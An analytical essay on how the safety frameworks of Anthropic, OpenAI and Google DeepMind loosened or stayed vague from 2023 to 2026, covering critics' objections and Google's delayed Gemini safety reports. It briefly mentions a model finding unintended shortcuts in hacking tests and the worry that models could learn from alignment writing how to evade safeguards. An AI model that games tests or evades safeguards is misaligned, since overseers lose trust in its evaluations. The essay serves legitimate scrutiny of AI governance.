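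The commenter's worry proved well founded. Readers in 2024 had been asked to trust Anthropic's promise to define each level before reaching the one below it, but Anthropic withdrew that promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come in discrete groups. It did add some higher thresholds, including one for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons, and it committed to reconsidering the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

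### How both policies loosened

OpenAI replaced its beta policy with version 2 in April 2025. OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings, kept high and critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Mowshowitz reviewed the new version the following month and had two fundamental disagreements with it. First, he objected that it covered only dangers OpenAI could name and measure in advance, repeating his earlier complaint about unforeseen risks. Second, he disagreed with OpenAI's expectation that ordinary safeguards, applied in several layers, would be enough for models at the high level and probably at the critical level too. He had suspected that OpenAI was planning to rely on such safeguards, and had hoped it would see the problem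 once it had to write the plan down.

Anthropic went further in version 3 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The commitment to pause had been central until then. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called it perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the most demanding safety standards into the second group. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

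Anthropic justifies this as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company pauses while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

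Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have good protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack such evidence about its rivals, which is an obvious weakness. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but this doesn't commit it to one.

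In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It requires outside review when a report on models above the automated research threshold omits important information. It describes the roadmap goals as public targets it will grade itself against rather than hard commitments, which brings its policy closer to DeepMind's 2024 policy.

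The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone at Anthropic in a personal capacity, defends the change. Its author expected some people to be upset, but argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The first version fits this description poorly. Its explicit exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and a footnote ruled out using the dangers of other companies' models to excuse those of Anthropic's own. Under version 3, Anthropic can give major weight to a comparison with competitors when deciding whether to go ahead, if the board and an independent trust approve.

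GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, honesty about such constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It describes the new reports as valuable, though they still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adequate replacements.

Anthropic did hold a model back later that year, as its chief executive announced in an essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, the company postponed the release by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Delaying the release of a finished product is a smaller step than the pause in training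 that the 2023 policy could have required. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, and that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news.

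## How binding the framework was and how the criticism was received

Version 1.0 of DeepMind's framework contained very few commitments that the company could break. Public commitments give outsiders something to hold a company to, which a policy that only describes the company's expectations does not. Even a company that makes such commitments can keep to their wording and defeat their purpose, for example by running the promised tests too carelessly to find anything. Mowshowitz feared that OpenAI would do this or ignore its promises altogether.

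In *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, Stein-Perlman noticed that the document often uses the word "aim" but never "commit". Mowshowitz repeated the point, crediting him. Google DeepMind aimed to have the framework running by early 2025, was "aiming" to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute, and said it "will aim" to cover more risks in future versions. *I read every major AI lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a later comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic describing its policy as "a public commitment" and DeepMind describing its own as "a set of protocols".

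Counting words makes theframework seem slightly less binding than it is, because DeepMind also wrote that it "will" define early warning tests, design them with an adequate safety buffer, and draw up a response plan when a model passes them. But Stein-Perlman's deeper objection was that the framework wasn't precise enough for anyone to commit to. DeepMind couldn't promise specific protections because it had yet to choose them, though it could have promised to test regularly.

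He also found no procedure for amending the policy, no outside checks, and no commitment to publish test results or even to announce that a model had reached a threshold. DeepMind said only that it was "exploring" internal policies for alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies". Stein-Perlman thought companies should publish both firm commitments and looser expectations, and make clear which is which. He found DeepMind's account of its plans helpful but didn't think it deserved much credit without any commitments.

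### What the halt clause requires

Version 1.0 of the framework has one sentence about stopping, which applies if a model reaches the early warning thresholds before suitable protections are ready. Mowshowitz read that sentence as a promise to halt both development and deployment.

The framework lets DeepMind run more precise tests instead of halting. If DeepMind does halt, it has to put on hold only "further deployment or development", so it could hold back a release and continue training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists halting deployment and halting development as separate commitments.

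But the end of the sentence requires DeepMind, whichever option it chooses, to have the right security before a model reaches the CCL and the right safeguards before release. A better test can't meet these requirements by itself. It may show that the first alarm was premature, but if it confirms that the model is close, DeepMind has to finish the security work or stop training. So Mowshowitz was roughly right about what the clause eventually requires, but DeepMind could take longer to reach that point than he assumed, and it would decide for itself when it had.

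Suppose a model in training passes the early warning tests for cyber enablement 1, the level at which it could enable an amateur to disrupt critical national infrastructure. Its weights have only ordinary industry security, and nobody has built safeguards against this kind of misuse. If "will" and "would" are read as strictly as possible, DeepMind has to do the following:

- write a response plan based on the test results, any other risks it has found and the intended use of the model;
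- pause development or deployment, or add protocols such as a more precise test;
- secure the weights appropriately before the model reaches the CCL;
- withhold a model that has reached the CCL until it has appropriate safeguards.

The text leaves a good deal open:

- which security and deployment levels are appropriate for this CCL;
- when the response plan is due and who approves it;
- how accurate the more precise test has to be, and whether anyone outside DeepMind checks it;
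- how far staff may use the model in the meantime;
- what DeepMind does with the weights if the model turns out to have crossed the line already;
- whether the government or the public hears about any of it.

Two companies could follow this text in good faith and behave very differently. One might stop training the same day, while the other might keep training, write a harder test, conclude from it that the model is still below the CCL, and release the model with its usual safeguards.

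### DeepMind's reply and other reactions

DeepMind's side of the argument appeared in the comments under Stein-Perlman's critique. In a later edit, Stein-Perlman credits "Rohin" with one of the answers, so the main reply evidently came from Rohin Shah, who heads the company's work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability.

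Shah wrote that DeepMind preferred to try the framework out for a while and fix any problems, since the science was young and best practices would have to change. The company was running the tests anyway, and had published dangerous capability results in its Gemini 1.5 technical report. He was also glad that the leadership took commitments seriously and thought carefully about which ones to make, and he gave the framework and Google's White House commitments as examples.

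Shah also cleared up two ambiguities in a forum comment, which was useful but did not amend the policy. "Deployment" meant external release unless the text said otherwise. The three-month testing interval was meant to cover models already in public use, though he admitted the wording didn't convey this. Stein-Perlman was delighted by the second answer. The first bothered him because two weeks earlier he had sent a senior DeepMind employee advice on avoiding ambiguities in such policies, and the first item was to clarify how they apply to internal use.

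Other readers mostly sided with Stein-Perlman. One had independently reached the same verdict, "weak and unambitious", but praised DeepMind for naming runaway growth in AI capabilities as a source of risk. This reader also worried that a company as large as DeepMind might struggle to enforce its rules if several major teams and dozens of research projects were all fine-tuning a model just below a CCL. Another reader thanked Stein-Perlman for criticising the companies, since many people in the field have strong reasons to stay on good terms with them.

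Commenters in the thread also disagreed about whether halting is the right standard. One doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI could resist using dangerously capable models internally, given the competition. Another agreed but thought that refusing to use such models was unnecessary. This commenter estimated that a very careful developer could deploy models at Anthropic's ASL-4 with less than a 5 per cent risk, but that getting below 1 per cent would probably take stronger methods. On that view, the quality of the safeguards matters more than a promise to stop, so DeepMind's lack of protection plans is a worse fault than its lack of commitments.

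Mowshowitz's review drew hardly any debate. On his newsletter's site, one reader told him that two tables had lost rows in pasting, and he fixed them. Another recommended a talk by DeepMind's Mary Phuong in which, the reader said, she explained that the team was already studying persuasion and misalignment but hadn't got far enough to include them in the framework. On the forum LessWrong, Stein-Perlman disagreed with him about persuasion. The review came a month after the framework, and by then DeepMind had answered most of the same objections elsewhere, which may be why nobody took up the argument again.

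### The case against commitments

In 2024 Shah defended the lack of commitments as a trial period. By the time Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 4 December 2025, he opposed firm safety commitments in general, because research keeps changing people's minds about what is safe. He was speaking for himself and not for Google.

His example was training data. Two or three years earlier, many researchers had wanted to train models on more writing about AI alignment so that the models could help with the research. The prevailing opinion is now close to the opposite, because a model may learn from such texts how to play a malicious AI and which safeguards it would have to evade. A company that had committed to the first idea would now be bound to a harmful practice.

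Shah also thought commitments don't work, because a company can get out of one if it wants to. He pointed to Anthropic, which had used the word "commit" freely in its first policy and then softened many of the passages. He said Google is "very paranoid about commitments" and about any public statement of what it does. He therefore considered version 1.0 a more accurate guide to Google's behaviour than a bolder text, and on this point he trusted Google more than Anthropic or OpenAI.

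Events supported part of his argument when Anthropic dropped its central pause commitment less than three months after the interview. But Anthropic had to do so publicly and give its reasons, whereas DeepMind could have decided against pausing without changing version 1.0. Even a promise that a company can break helps outsiders see when it changes course.

Wiblin raised the problem of people who may not trust DeepMind's staff to act well when the time comes. In response, Shah favoured outside scrutiny, ideally by expert auditors with enough access to learn the details, or failing that, through public scorecards. His favourite scorecard was AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman runs. But he was wary of a commitment to give evaluators access, because tests for weapons of mass destruction involve dangerous information that an outside group might not protect as well as Google does.

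In the longer transcript, posted on LessWrong as *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, he argued that people should judge companies by what they do. A rule written in advance can't adapt to new evidence, and clever people under pressure will get round it unless it is so strict that it becomes very burdensome. This is a fair objection to detailed rules, but a weaker one to a rule about who must approve a release, because nobody has to predict the science to write it.

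Shah said his team has an advisory role and no veto. If it recommends against a launch and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagrees, Pichai's decision stands. In practice, Shah would first take a concern to his manager, Anca Dragan. She was one of the three people who announced the framework in 2024 and now also helps lead the later stages of Gemini's training. Shah thought giving his team a veto would treat the team and the company as adversaries, which he considered unhealthy.

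Stein-Perlman had come to a bleaker view by early 2025, when he advised readers to assume that every AI company does whatever its leadership wants and called all existing policies of this kind very weak. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Mowshowitz reviewed a long technical paper from DeepMind on AGI safety. The paper treats misalignment as one of four main areas of risk, which is a great advance on version 1.0. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the review raised the question of how seriously anyone could take such documents as company policy. Another reader of the paper thought that DeepMind's safety work suffered less from a lack of good plans than from the leadership's reluctance to pay for them.

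### The wording of the later versions

Version 2.0 was the obvious place for firmer language if version 1.0 was a trial, but Stein-Perlman found it "not very commitment-y". DeepMind now "intended" to test its most powerful models "regularly", which is vaguer than the sixfold interval it had aimed for in 2024. It described its recommended security levels as current thinking that it might adjust. If a model reached a CCL and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, DeepMind would "aim to share information" with the authorities where this would help the development of safe AI. That is more definite than the "exploring" of version 1.0, but DeepMind could reasonably promise to report such a risk.

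Stein-Perlman thought the deployment section might be firmer, and he was right. It requires an approved safety case before general release, which is a duty with a clear trigger and consequence, even though the company's own people decide whether the case meets the standard.

The introductions changed less. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework 3*, companies' advance plans are meant "to ensure severe risks are adequately mitigated", which names a result as well as a procedure. Companies should now involve outsiders "where required or appropriate", while the earlier text had only "where appropriate". *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* keeps both phrases. They describe what policies of this type are for, so they add little to what Google itself has to do.

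Version 3.0 also has a more definite rule about when to assess a model. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of that version, quotes Google as writing "we conduct a risk assessment" for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. The rule also covers later releases with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The wording is firm, but Google decides what counts as meaningful, and this became a point of dispute within months.

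### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the public pledges

On 21 May 2024, four days after publishing version 1.0 of the framework, Google made separate commitments by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit in Seoul. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists several of the pledges. Signatories would be publicly transparent about how they carried out their safety evaluations, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They would share more detailed information with their home governments. They would also explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments and academics played in assessing their models.

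Google had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. Each report would cover the safety tests, the model's limitations, its effects on society and the results of attempts to break it.

These pledges were tested in late March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as its most capable model, without a safety report. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later it still hadn't appeared. Google didn't answer Fortune's question about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, concluded that companies that couldn't meet even these basic promises were releasing models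 too quickly.

Google published its first report on the model almost a month after the release. A reader defended the delay in an online discussion, arguing that the Seoul pledge on reporting capabilities sets no deadline. Google may have kept to the wording of the pledge, but the delay did little to serve its purpose, since people need the safety information most when they start using a model. The campaign group PauseAI rejected a different excuse, that the model was only "experimental", in *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Anyone on the internet could use the model, so in PauseAI's view Google had deployed it.

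Google's silence about government testing is harder to excuse, because it had pledged to explain how outsiders were involved and could have met that pledge by saying that they weren't. Nolan and Kahn called the silence a potential violation.

None of this breached the framework. Neither its first version nor the duties Stein-Perlman quoted from the second required a public report at release, which is why critics relied on the White House and Seoul pledges. In 2024, Shah had cited the White House commitments as an example of how seriously Google took its promises, so the episode also counts against his later claim that the company can be relied on to do what it says.

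### Reports under the framework

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, which it released in November 2025 with a model card, a short public description of the model. That month it also published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine learning R&D and manipulation, with an exploratory section on misalignment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no CCL. Google relied on the same tests for Gemini 3 Flash, on the grounds that it was less capable.

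Mowshowitz reviewed the report in *Gemini 3*. He didn't think the model posed the kind of danger the framework covers, and he accepted Google's finding that it was well short of the machine learning R&D thresholds. He was also pleased that Google tested for manipulation, which other major companies didn't treat as a top-level threat. But he found the report "highly frustrating to read" because Google kept leaving out the numbers he needed.

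In its manipulation study, Google had 610 people discuss a topic with a chatbot or read flashcards with common arguments, and reported odds ratios of 3.44 and 3.57 without a baseline. An odds ratio of 3.5 could mean an almost harmless rise in the success rate from 1 per cent to about 3.4 per cent, or an alarming rise from 50 per cent to about 78 per cent. Mowshowitz suspected that Google was hiding bad figures. He had no direct evidence, but he noted that the earlier paper behind the method had published its baseline.

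Google also withheld the results of its tests of the safeguards and of a laboratory trial on whether Gemini 2.5 helped people with biological work. Its outside testers remained anonymous. A reader of the review pointed out that named testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts, even if their full reports needed more time.

The cybersecurity results come close to the case of a model that passes its early warning tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already set off the alert for cyberattacks, and Google kept protections in place for Gemini 3 Pro. The new model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, up from 6, and found an unintended shortcut in two of them. Google still judged that it fell short of the Critical Capability Level (CCL). Mowshowitz complained that the model was passing the old test and that Google was relying on a harder new one that it didn't show. Version 1.0 of the framework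 had allowed more precise testing instead of a halt. Google's decision may have been right, but outsiders couldn't check it, and Mowshowitz believed the model gave attackers substantial help.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google went back to a brief summary, which Mowshowitz discussed in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The model had reached several alert thresholds, all of which Gemini 3 Pro had already reached. Google reported impressive gains in machine learning R&D and in misalignment-related tests but said the model was too inconsistent to qualify. Mowshowitz thought the summary was much better than nothing but still "rather unacceptable" for a model that might be the most capable available.

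Mowshowitz was angrier about an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing power on each answer. Google had released the upgrade shortly before, with large gains on difficult benchmarks but no safety results. After correcting its first statement, Google said that the improvement did not trigger any requirements under the framework, but that it had run extra tests and would share the results. Those results later suggested that Deep Think was no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for its higher cost.

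Noam Brown of OpenAI thought the critics were missing the real problem. He argued that anyone willing to spend enough could already build a system around existing models that outperformed Deep Think, so companies should test how capable a model becomes with, say, $1,000 of computing power per task. Mowshowitz agreed that developers should run such tests, but said that working out how to spend the money well is a large part of the difficulty, so a company that packages the method makes the capability much easier to misuse.

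Google's reading of its own rule may have been defensible, and the tests seem to have supported its judgement of the risk. But it did not tell the public which rules applied until people asked. For Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026, Google again published a separate report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*.
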